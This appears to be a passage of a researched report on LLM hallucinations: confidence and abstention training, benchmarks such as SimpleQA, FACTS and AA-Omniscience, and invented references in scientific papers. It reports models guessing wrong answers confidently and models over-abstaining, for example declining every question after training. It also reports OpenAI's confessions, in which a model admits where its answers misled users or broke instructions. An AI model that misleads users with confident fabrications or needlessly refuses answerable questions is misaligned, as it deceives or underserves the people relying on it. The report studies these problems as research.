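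The attempt failed. The model abstained at about the same rate regardless of the threshold stated in the prompt, and it declined too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty. The experiment was preliminary and used one small model, so it does not rule the idea out. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites the failure and proposes another way to train models to follow a stated target.

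Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence, and averaged the reward over all thresholds. If every threshold is equally likely, the average is 2qc − q², which is the MIT formula written differently. A separate rule can withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below the user's threshold.

This worked much better. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by stated confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.90. GPT-5 scored 0.71, but it solved 68.0% of the problems, while the trained model solved 39.5%. The comparison also favours the small model because the researchers trained it for this task and only prompted GPT-5 to state its confidence.

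They next tested the model on SimpleQA without any training on factual questions. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so some of the ability carried over from mathematics. The abstract's claim that its calibration error matched that of frontier models such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is too strong. The error was 0.46 for the trained model, 0.45 for Gemini, 0.31 for Grok and 0.10 for GPT-5. The trained model answered fewer than 6% of the questions correctly, so it would have been far better calibrated if it had stated 0% confidence every time.

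### Rewarding abstention and admissions

Training rewards can discourage abstention in the same way benchmarks do. *TruthRL* (2025) gives the example of two responses to the same question, one false and one an abstention. If both score −1, neither is above average, so training favours neither. If the abstention scores 0 instead, training favours it over the false response. If the other response is correct and scores 1, the abstention scores lower, so training discourages needless caution.

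*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) adds a penalty for wrong answers to the training reward, similar to the one Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, answering increases the expected reward only when the model is more than 99% confident.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied r, the reward for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p − 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if p is above (1 + r)/2. The six researchers, all at the University of Southern California, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that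 order.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The questions had four options, so a random guess was right 25% of the time. At a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, abstaining was never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. Granite answered fewer than half of the questions correctly before training, and it stopped answering altogether as the reward for abstaining rose. According to the abstract, rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with Granite answering no questions at 0.3.

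Qwen did better. Before training, it gave 65.4% correct and 27.3% wrong answers when the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option. After training with a reward of 0.3, it lost about one correct answer for each wrong answer it avoided. That could be worthwhile in medicine but not in a quiz. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

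On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had almost no such answers to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore taught it the response first, by making "I don't know" the target answer for a randomly chosen 30% of the training questions. After reinforcement learning, 35% of its answers were correct and 26% were wrong, compared with 66% and 34% without this step. Teaching abstention thus lowered wrong answers by 8 percentage points and correct answers by 31, although the two runs also used different rewards for abstaining.

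In December 2025, OpenAI published experiments with "confessions", which a model writes after its answer to report where the answer misled the user or broke instructions. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write them and rewarded each confession only for its honesty, so admitting a guess did not reduce the reward for the answer. OpenAI reported that the model often confessed when its answer was at fault, and that training improved this modestly. Confessions are closer to error detection than to prevention, because the user still receives the wrong answer.

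### Answering from documents

Retrieval requires no change to the model, and it works well for short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, and they consider that benchmark almost exhausted for models that can search.

Their own test, from the Swiss university EPFL and research institutes in Tübingen, is much harder. It starts from 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and another model asks follow-up questions. Except in programming, the judging system extracts each claim, opens the source the model cited and checks whether it supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of the time without web search and about 30% with it.

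Retrieval therefore halved the errors but left many that are hard to notice. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but described its questions as time-sensitive, although they are meant to have answers that do not change over time. The rates do not apply to ordinary use, because Fan and colleagues chose questions that call for obscure knowledge. In a check of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

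Models still make errors when they are given the documents directly and don't depend on a search to find them. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, put the documents into the prompts of 35 open models. He invented a set of facts, used templates to turn them into documents, and included questions about people or details that the documents never mentioned. Any specific answer to such a question is a fabrication, so a program can mark it without a human or another model.

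With documents totalling 32,000 tokens, the best model fabricated answers to 1.19% of these trick questions, and other leading models did so for 5–7%. At 200,000 tokens, every model that could accept that much text fabricated answers to more than 10%. A model may be good at finding facts but bad at noticing when they are missing. GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3 Coder 480B had similar overall accuracy at 32,000 tokens, about 90–92%, but GLM fabricated answers to 3–6% of the trick questions and Qwen to 13–15%. Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, a software vendor. Real documents are messier than his templates.

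*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three commercial products on questions about a collection of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. Google's NotebookLM, which is built around citing the user's documents, hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers, ChatGPT in 6 of 15, and Gemini in 4 of 10. These results suggest that the products differ, but the samples are too small to establish by how much.

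Some researchers now combine retrieval with the training methods described above. *CalibraRL* (2026), for example, applies confidence-based reinforcement learning to systems that use retrieval. China's national science foundation supported the work.

### What universities and companies can train

The published training experiments at companies use models no larger than those at universities.

| Study | Institutions | Models trained | What marks the answers |
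|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (*Learning to Reason for Factuality*) | Meta, University of Washington | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B with web search |
| Chen and colleagues (*Train for Truth*) | University of Washington, Allen Institute for AI, Carnegie Mellon University | Qwen3 4B and 8B | Qwen3 32B with stored web pages |
| Damani and colleagues | MIT | Qwen2.5 7B | Known answers |
| Wu and colleagues | ByteDance, Carnegie Mellon University, Fudan University | Qwen3 4B | Known answers |
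| Jha and colleagues | University of Southern California | Granite 3.3 2B, Qwen3 4B | Known answers |

The gap in computing power between groups is clearest when they check long answers. Meta used 32 Nvidia H100 chips just to check claims, and another 40 to train the model and generate its answers. The Washington team was able to run its checker on eight H100s because it stored the web pages in advance and read each answer in one pass. Each run at the University of Southern California took about a day on older or less powerful chips. Checking a response against a known answer takes hardly any computing power, which helps to explain why smaller groups work on short questions and mathematics.

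University groups also depend on companies for their starting models. All the models in the table come from companies, and four of the five studies used Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Meta has released its training code, questions and faster version of VeriScore, so other groups can reuse the method if they have enough chips.

None of the five studies in the table trained a frontier model. Companies can go further by training their most capable models, as OpenAI did with confessions. There are also web search results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were frontier models when tested, though newer models have since replaced them. Companies may train their products with similar rewards without publishing the results, but outsiders can't separate the effect of one reward from the other changes between two models.

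Some evidence suggests that the methods work at different model sizes. The Washington reward cut errors in long answers by 43% in the 4B model and 39% in the 8B model. On short questions, it helped the larger model more. Jha and colleagues likewise found that the larger of their two models kept answering at rewards where the smaller one stopped. But these comparisons cover a very narrow range of sizes, and Granite and Qwen also differ in other ways.

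Larger models may also gain less from being trained to state their confidence. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.84 without the ByteDance training, compared with 0.70 for the trained 4B model.

In both studies of long answers, the checker was at least four times the size of the model being trained. A company training its best model has no larger model to use as a checker, although web pages would still provide outside evidence. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the model, training could reward those mistakes.

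The choice of reward probably matters for large models too. The Meta team found support for 44.7% of the claims made by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and 55.0% of those made by DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. The researchers attribute the difference to R1's developers training it mainly on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with little attention to factual accuracy. They did not test this explanation by retraining R1 with a factuality reward.

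## Benchmarks, leaderboards and shared tasks

The ByteDance team tested its confidence training on SimpleQA, a set of questions from OpenAI, and Kalai and colleagues tested their scoring rule on the same questions. Such benchmarks let separate groups compare their results. Many also have a *leaderboard*, a public ranking of models. Model companies, a testing firm and universities build benchmarks for factual errors. These benchmarks reward different behaviour, so a model can come first on one and eleventh on another.

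### SimpleQA and its corrected version

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one correct answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Paid annotators wrote each question, then saw four answers to it from OpenAI's models and kept it only if at least one was wrong. A second annotator then answered the question independently, and OpenAI dropped it if the two annotators' answers differed.

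ChatGPT marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged response counts as incorrect if any part of it contradicts the reference answer. The researchers read 300 marked responses and disagreed with two marks.

The paper's single-number score is the F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If c is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and a is the share it attempts, then

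F = 2c / (1 + a)

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, for an F-score of 38.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% wrongly, for an F-score of 35.0%. GPT-4o ranked higher on F-score, although it gave far more wrong answers. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones would reverse the order, giving GPT-4o about −23 and Claude about −7.

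The F-score still rewards a lot of guessing. By the formula, an extra guess tends to raise the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so guessing would have helped GPT-4o's score whenever it was more than about 19% sure. The paper credits Adam Kalai with pointing out this weakness and suggests a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

Some of the reference answers are wrong or incomplete. To estimate how many, OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the benchmark's questions, and the marking program rejected 56 of the answers. Fifteen of the rejected answers were correct, and 13 were the annotator's mistakes. The other 28 were rejected because of faults in the benchmark, so Wei and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 3%. One faulty question was about when an exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which it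 had done in two different years.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found other faults, such as 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The five researchers, all at Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed 1,231 that shared a source page with another question, and 809 whose sources were websites that restrict how AI companies use their text. They also balanced the topics and kinds of answer, and accepted a range of values for numerical answers, such as any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022 for Lilongwe, Malawi.

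Late in this process, the Google team checked the remaining 1,218 questions against several sources and removed 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. This rate is not directly comparable with OpenAI's estimate of 3%, because when choosing between similar questions, the team had preferred ones that three leading models all got wrong. Questions with wrong reference answers are especially likely to be chosen this way, since a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Any benchmark that selects for difficulty in this way can collect faulty questions, so it needs checking after the selection as well as before.

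Correcting the answers and accepting ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 58.4%. Removing 73 easy questions then lowered it to 55.6%, which was still the highest score of any model in the study.

### Google's FACTS suite

SimpleQA covers only short questions, and Wei and colleagues said it was unknown whether models that do well on them also write accurate long answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four tests that cover more kinds of use. The researchers work at Google, some of them at its data-science platform Kaggle, which runs the tests.

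- The memory test has 2,104 questions on subjects that interest many users. Wikipedia contains all the answers, but models have to answer without searching.
- In the search test, models can use a search tool.
- The image test has 1,522 questions about pictures.
- The document test measures whether long answers are faithful to a supplied document.

Other language models mark the answers. The overall score is the average accuracy on the four tests, in per cent. The table gives results from December 2025 for six of the 15 models.

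| Model | Average | Memory | Search | Images | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 | 69.6 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 25.7 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46.5 | 33.2 | 65.0 | 33.1 | 54.8 |

The average hides large differences between the tests. Gemini 3 Pro did 20 points better than its predecessor on search and 13 points better on memory, but 5 points worse on documents. Someone choosing a model to summarise contracts should look at the document score rather than the average.

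An answer on the image test must include the essential facts and contradict nothing. In one example, a model's description of a mural of the alphabet included all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's black signature was white.

When the model that marks these answers reported a contradiction, human annotators agreed only about 63% of the time. The top three models on this test are within 3 points of each other, and each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so their ranking is unreliable.

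### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that penalises wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program based on language models wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed unclear ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

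Models answer without search tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partially correct. The score is

score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The penalty of one point per wrong answer is an example of the fixed penalty that Wei and colleagues suggested. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. The most cautious model tested attempted 42% of the questions.

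Claude Opus 4.1 led that first ranking in November 2025 with a score of just 4.8. A month later, it came eleventh of 15 on FACTS, which tests additional skills and also treats abstention differently. Declining a FACTS memory question earns no more than a wrong answer, whereas AA-Omniscience favours models that decline. In its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI to higher accuracy.

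Scores have risen quickly since then. By April 2026, the highest was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a harder one of 3,000 questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the new version drops questions that had become too easy and corrects others that were ambiguous or wrong.

Most models score lower on the new set, but the best newer ones still score far higher than the leaders of a year earlier. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon led in early November 2026 with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%, which together with its score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and only about 5% wrongly.

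### One model, several error rates

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported an accuracy of 57% on the original question set and a hallucination rate of 86%. These cannot both be shares of all the questions. The company calculates the hallucination rate as

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

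GPT-5.5 did not correctly answer 43% of the questions. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or 37% of all the questions (0.43 × 0.86). Subtracting 37 from the 57% it answered correctly gives 20, which matches its overall score that month on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page.

The table shows the same calculation for three other models. The first two columns for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini are estimates from their published scores and hallucination rates. The third column leaves out partial answers. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 come from the launch in November 2025, except its score, which is calculated from the others.

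| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of correct and wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 29% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 30% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | −6 |

The hallucination rate in the table measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Users usually want to know the chance that a particular answer is wrong, which the rate does not measure. Haiku has the lowest rate even though more than half of its answers were wrong, while most answers from GPT-5.5, which has the highest rate, were right.

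The rate can also rise when a model improves. In the earlier example of 60 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, the rate is 50%. If the model then correctly answers 10 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%.

Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* calculates that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one by dividing its hallucination rate (86%) by its accuracy (57%). These percentages have different denominators, and the correct ratio is 37/57, or 0.65. The article also gives Claude Opus 4.7 an accuracy of about 57%, which would have produced a score of about 42, not 26. The article may have mistakenly used Claude's score on a general index of ability, which was 57. With both errors corrected, GPT-5.5 gave about 1.5 times as many wrong answers per correct answer as Claude, not 2.4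 times as many. The article also says that nobody can check the company's definition, but the company had published it five months earlier.

Benchmarks for summaries use a different denominator. Vectara, a company that sells search software, has a leaderboard that reports the share of a model's summaries that contain something the source document does not support. A model can have a low rate there and a high one on AA-Omniscience, because it is given the facts when it summarises but has to recall obscure ones for AA-Omniscience.

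### Chinese and American models

The published FACTS results cover models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI but mostly omit those from Chinese companies. *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison by the University of Hong Kong's business school, ranks 37 Chinese and US models by the average of two scores. The factual score covers tasks such as finding information and spotting false premises. The faithfulness score is broader than the usual meaning of the word, because it covers following instructions, including those on format, as well as consistency with the supplied text.

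GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode came first with an overall score of 86, which combines 72 for factuality and 100 for faithfulness. The top six models were all American, but other American models ranked below the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, which came seventh with 73. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ninth, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was second to last.

HKU Business School also concludes that reasoning models hallucinate less than ordinary ones, but its table only weakly supports this. Four models appear in both an ordinary and a "thinking" version. Thinking raised the scores of Claude 4 Opus and Qwen 3 by 2 or 3 points, but lowered those of Doubao 1.5 Pro by 1 point and Grok 3 by 7. The announcement omits the number of questions and the scoring method, so readers cannot tell which of these differences could be due to chance.

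The next table compares the main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Maker | Items | Main score | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | OpenAI | 4,326 | Share correct, or F-score | Gemini 3 Pro, 71% correct (four models tested, February 2026) |
| SimpleQA Verified | Google | 1,000 | F-score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.6% (September 2025) |
| FACTS | Google | Four tests, two of them with 3,626 items together | Average accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro, 68.8% (December 2025) |
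| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Artificial Analysis | 3,000 | Correct minus wrong, per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 (November 2026) |
| Hong Kong ranking | University of Hong Kong | Not in the announcement | Average of two scores out of 100 | GPT-5 (Thinking), 86 (2025) |

### A shared task from Helsinki

Benchmarks rank finished models, whereas a *shared task* is a public competition in which many teams work on the same research problem with the same data. The organisers publish a call and a set of labelled examples, which teams use to build their systems. The organisers then release test data without labels and score the predictions teams submit. Many teams also describe their methods in short papers.

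SHROOM is a series of shared tasks on detecting hallucinations, led from the University of Helsinki. Mickus and colleagues' 2024 English dataset covered several kinds of generated text, and Vázquez and colleagues extended the work to other languages in 2025. Mickus and Vázquez also helped build a later dataset, which Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025) describe in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*. The 15-person team came from nine universities in eight countries, including the Czech Republic, India, Canada and South Korea.

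The researchers began with 293 award-winning papers on language processing. Native speakers with training in the subject wrote 100 questions about the papers for each of nine languages. One question in Malayalam, for example, asks which Indian languages a paper's test set includes. Sixteen open models produced the answers, and annotators marked more than 7,000 of them for factual errors and fluency. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination only if it was both fluent and false, because a garbled false answer is unlikely to mislead anyone.

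The dataset includes labelled training examples in English, French, Hindi, Italian and Spanish. It has only test data in Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu, so detectors have to work in these four languages without having seen examples of them from the dataset.

The researchers tried six existing detection methods, and most configurations did about as well as random guessing or worse. The models' main problem was false content in English, French and Hindi, and poor fluency in Gujarati and Telugu. How often models hallucinated about a paper did not clearly depend on its number of citations. It did depend on the type of question, although the researchers used a language model to sort the questions into types.

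The labels are also weak because only one person judged each answer, usually the person who wrote the question. These annotators were specialists, so they were probably more accurate than the individual annotators for TRIVIA+, but the dataset has no second judgments to check their labels against.

### Testing the fact-checkers

Several training methods depend on software that breaks an answer into claims and checks each one. Researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), home of the LM-Polygraph toolkit, built benchmarks for this kind of software. MBZUAI's *New resources for fact-checking LLMs presented at EMNLP* (2024) describes the benchmarks.

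The first, Factcheck-Bench, contains nearly 700 claims by language models, labelled by human annotators. It divides fact-checking into eight steps so that developers can find out which one fails. For example, to check the sentence "Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2020 and renamed it to X," a system first splits it into the claims that Musk bought Twitter, that he did so in 2020, and that he renamed it X. A system that treated the sentence as one claim might find evidence for the purchase and miss the wrong year. The system then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, decides which claims are worth checking, and finds evidence. Finally, it judges whether the evidence supports each claim, decides what needs correcting, corrects it, and revises the full answer.

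Some of the best automatic checkers missed nearly 40% of the false claims. If 10 out of 100 claims are false, a checker with that miss rate leaves about four undetected.

The second project, OpenFactCheck, is free software with three parts. One checks text that a user supplies, one tests a language model on several benchmarks, and one ranks fact-checking systems. Its developers found that search results depend on the user's location and that some claims are true only in certain regions. Old information also causes errors. If a person has recently left a long-held job, most web pages still name the former employer, so the checker may reject a correct claim.

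### Why repeated runs matter

Most benchmarks report average accuracy, which does not measure whether a model succeeds at the same task every time. Suppose two systems each complete 80% of their tasks on average. The first always succeeds at the same 80% and fails the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Over five attempts at each task, the first system succeeds every time on 80% of the tasks, and the second on only about 33% (0.8⁵).

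This matters most for *agents*, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. A user who gives an agent the same job every week needs it to succeed every time. Artificial Analysis therefore has agents attempt each of 80 data-analysis tasks five times and reports pass^5, the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeed. Most of its other agent tests still use the average.

Consistency differs from correctness, since the first system in the example also repeats its failures. A full account of reliability needs both average accuracy and the results of repeated runs.

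A model's overall score can also stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on some models and found that the score's standard deviation was below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1. They therefore score each model on a single run. That is enough to rank models, but the standard deviation would be only about 0.005 even if a model's answers to 900 of the 6,000 questions were randomly right half the time and wrong the other half, because changes on individual questions largely cancel out in the total.

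In some agent tests, a hallucination now counts as failure of the whole task. A legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the software company Harvey gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

### Leaked questions

Models learn from text on the web, so a model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training. Its score would then partly measure memory of the test. OpenAI published all of SimpleQA, and the corrected version reuses its questions, so newer models may have seen the answers to both.

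The usual defence is to keep some questions private. Google published half of the FACTS memory questions and kept the other half private, and Kaggle runs both halves itself. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published from the original AA-Omniscience. In October 2026, it compared 86 models' scores on the new set's public and private questions. The scores were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points.

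That comparison mainly shows that the two groups of questions are equally difficult, which is reassuring about the design. It provides little evidence about leakage so far, because the company made it when it launched the new set, and most of the models had probably had no chance to train on the public questions. If models later do better on the public questions than on the others, the gap will be good evidence of leakage.

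Google's researchers checked SimpleQA for wrong reference answers, but outsiders cannot do this when a benchmark's questions are private. They also have to trust whoever runs the test.

Even without leakage, benchmarks become less useful as models improve and nearly all of them score well. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped three older tests from version 4.0 of its general index and added AA-Omniscience, among others. Replacing tests keeps them useful but makes it harder to compare results over time. The company warns that scores on the two versions of AA-Omniscience are not directly comparable.

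### Makers that test their own models

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google built FACTS and that a Google model tops it. Google's models had the highest score on all four FACTS tests, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro also led SimpleQA Verified.

Results on other benchmarks suggest that the lead is at least partly real. When Kalai's team, mostly at OpenAI, tested four companies' models on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate. Google's models also led AA-Omniscience in April and November 2026. A company's choices in building a benchmark can also disadvantage its own models. OpenAI's annotators selected SimpleQA questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, which may have made the benchmark harder for them than for other models.

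A company can still influence a ranking through what it decides to measure. On the FACTS image test, Gemini models tended to include more of the essential facts, while GPT models contradicted the facts less often. Google requires answers to include the essential facts and avoid contradictions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. If the ranking had counted only the absence of contradictions, GPT-5 mini would have come first with 65.1%, against 58.8% for the best Gemini model. Google's rule is reasonable, because an answer without the essential facts is of little use, but a benchmark maker with different priorities could have defended the other rule.

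Outside testers are more independent, though they also have ties to the companies. OpenAI gave Artificial Analysis access to GPT-5.5 before its release, and in November 2026 Artificial Analysis announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to launch one of Google's benchmarks. Artificial Analysis also uses the companies' models to grade answers. It used a Gemini model for the original AA-Omniscience and uses an OpenAI model for the new version. Bias is less likely with short factual answers, which leave little room for judgement. For longer work, such as business reports, the firm uses models from three companies as judges to reduce the risk that a judge favours models from its own company.

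These rankings matter to the companies. OpenAI described Artificial Analysis's general index in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.5*. By November 2026, AA-Omniscience made up 15% of that index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. This gives developers who want a high place on the index some reason to reduce wrong answers, an incentive that Kalai and colleagues had proposed for mainstream benchmarks. Accuracy still counts for twice as much as a low hallucination rate.

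## Studies of errors in everyday use

Some researchers look for errors in the answers people get from AI products and in the documents people write with them, rather than testing models on benchmark questions. They include information scientists, lawyers, journalists, teachers and librarians, and most work outside the model companies. The errors often appear in their own institutions, for example when a journal prints a reference to a paper that does not exist or an assistant attributes a false claim to a broadcaster, and judging them can take specialist knowledge. The companies could study everyday errors more directly, because they hold records of users' conversations, but few of their papers deal with deployed systems. Outside researchers mostly examine published text or test products with their own questions.

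### Finding references that do not exist

Invented references are easier to check than most errors, because a cited paper either exists or does not. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for invented references among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Four of the six researchers are in Cornell University's information science department, and two are at the business school of the University of California, Berkeley.

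The papers date from 2020 to 2025 and come from four collections. The preprints and working papers come from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The journal articles come from PubMed Central, which covers medicine and the life sciences, and the researchers used a random 10% of its recent papers.

They set aside the 18% of references that gave no title, then checked the rest in three steps:

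1. A search program compared each title with the records in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It accepted near matches, such as titles that differed by up to three characters. This step matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, which left 2.33% unmatched. It also corrected titles that software had extracted wrongly, and a second search reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%.
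3. The researchers looked for the remaining references in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found the paper itself or at least three mentions of it. One mention was not enough, because Google Scholar can list an invented paper simply because someone has cited it.

An unmatched reference may still be real. It could be an article in an obscure journal, for example, or one whose title the author translated into English. Such mismatches were already common before ChatGPT, so Zhao and colleagues used their earlier frequency as a baseline. The *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives their regression, which in simplified notation is

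U = α + εₜ + γᵥ + η

Here U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched, α is a constant, and η is random variation. γᵥ adjusts for the journal or other venue the reference names. Without it, a shift towards citing journals that the databases cover poorly would look like a rise in invented references. The result of interest is εₜ, which measures how much more likely a reference is to be unmatched in month t than in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

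Suppose that 0.2% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.6% are unmatched now, with no change in the journals cited. The method would count the extra 0.4%, or two-thirds of today's unmatched references, as invented, but it does not show which ones.

This reasoning assumes that ordinary mistakes are about as common as they were in 2022. To test the results, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025, without using language models. In all four collections, the regression's estimate of the invented share fell within the margin of error of the students' count. That margin is up to about 10 percentage points either way, so the check supports only the rough size of the estimates.

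### The rise since 2024

The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, then began to rise, most steeply from the middle of 2024. The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data. The final column compares how much last authors had published before 2023, for papers containing invented references and for similar papers.

| Collection | Invented share of references | Invented references that month | Last author's earlier papers |
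|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 62% fewer |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 63% fewer |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 73% fewer |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 27% fewer |

Zhao and colleagues' total of 146,932 invented references for 2025 is a rough estimate. They projected the last four months by assuming that growth would continue at the same exponential rate. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total, and its count appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample, which averages only about 270,000 references a month. No one knows which models produced the invented references.

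Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accept some of a model's suggestions without checking them, and that wholly generated papers account for little of the problem.

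Rates of invented references were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Across arXiv's subfields, invented references were more common where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44). Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, but a second detection method gave a similar correlation (0.36). Single authors and small teams had much higher rates than large teams.

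As the table shows, the authors also tended to be less experienced, but by 2025 they were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models help newcomers write more papers, and that newcomers are less likely to notice when a reference is not real. The figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit hurried authors who publish more and check less.

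Invented references also distort who gets credit. The real researchers named in them had on average 69% more publications than those named in genuine references from the same month and field. Male names were also slightly overrepresented in the invented references.

Existing checks remove few of these errors. Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but do not systematically check references, and an estimated 79% of the invented references got through. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that about 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. The study itself may not have been peer reviewed, since preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) still presented it as a preprint in November 2026.

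### A smaller count by hand

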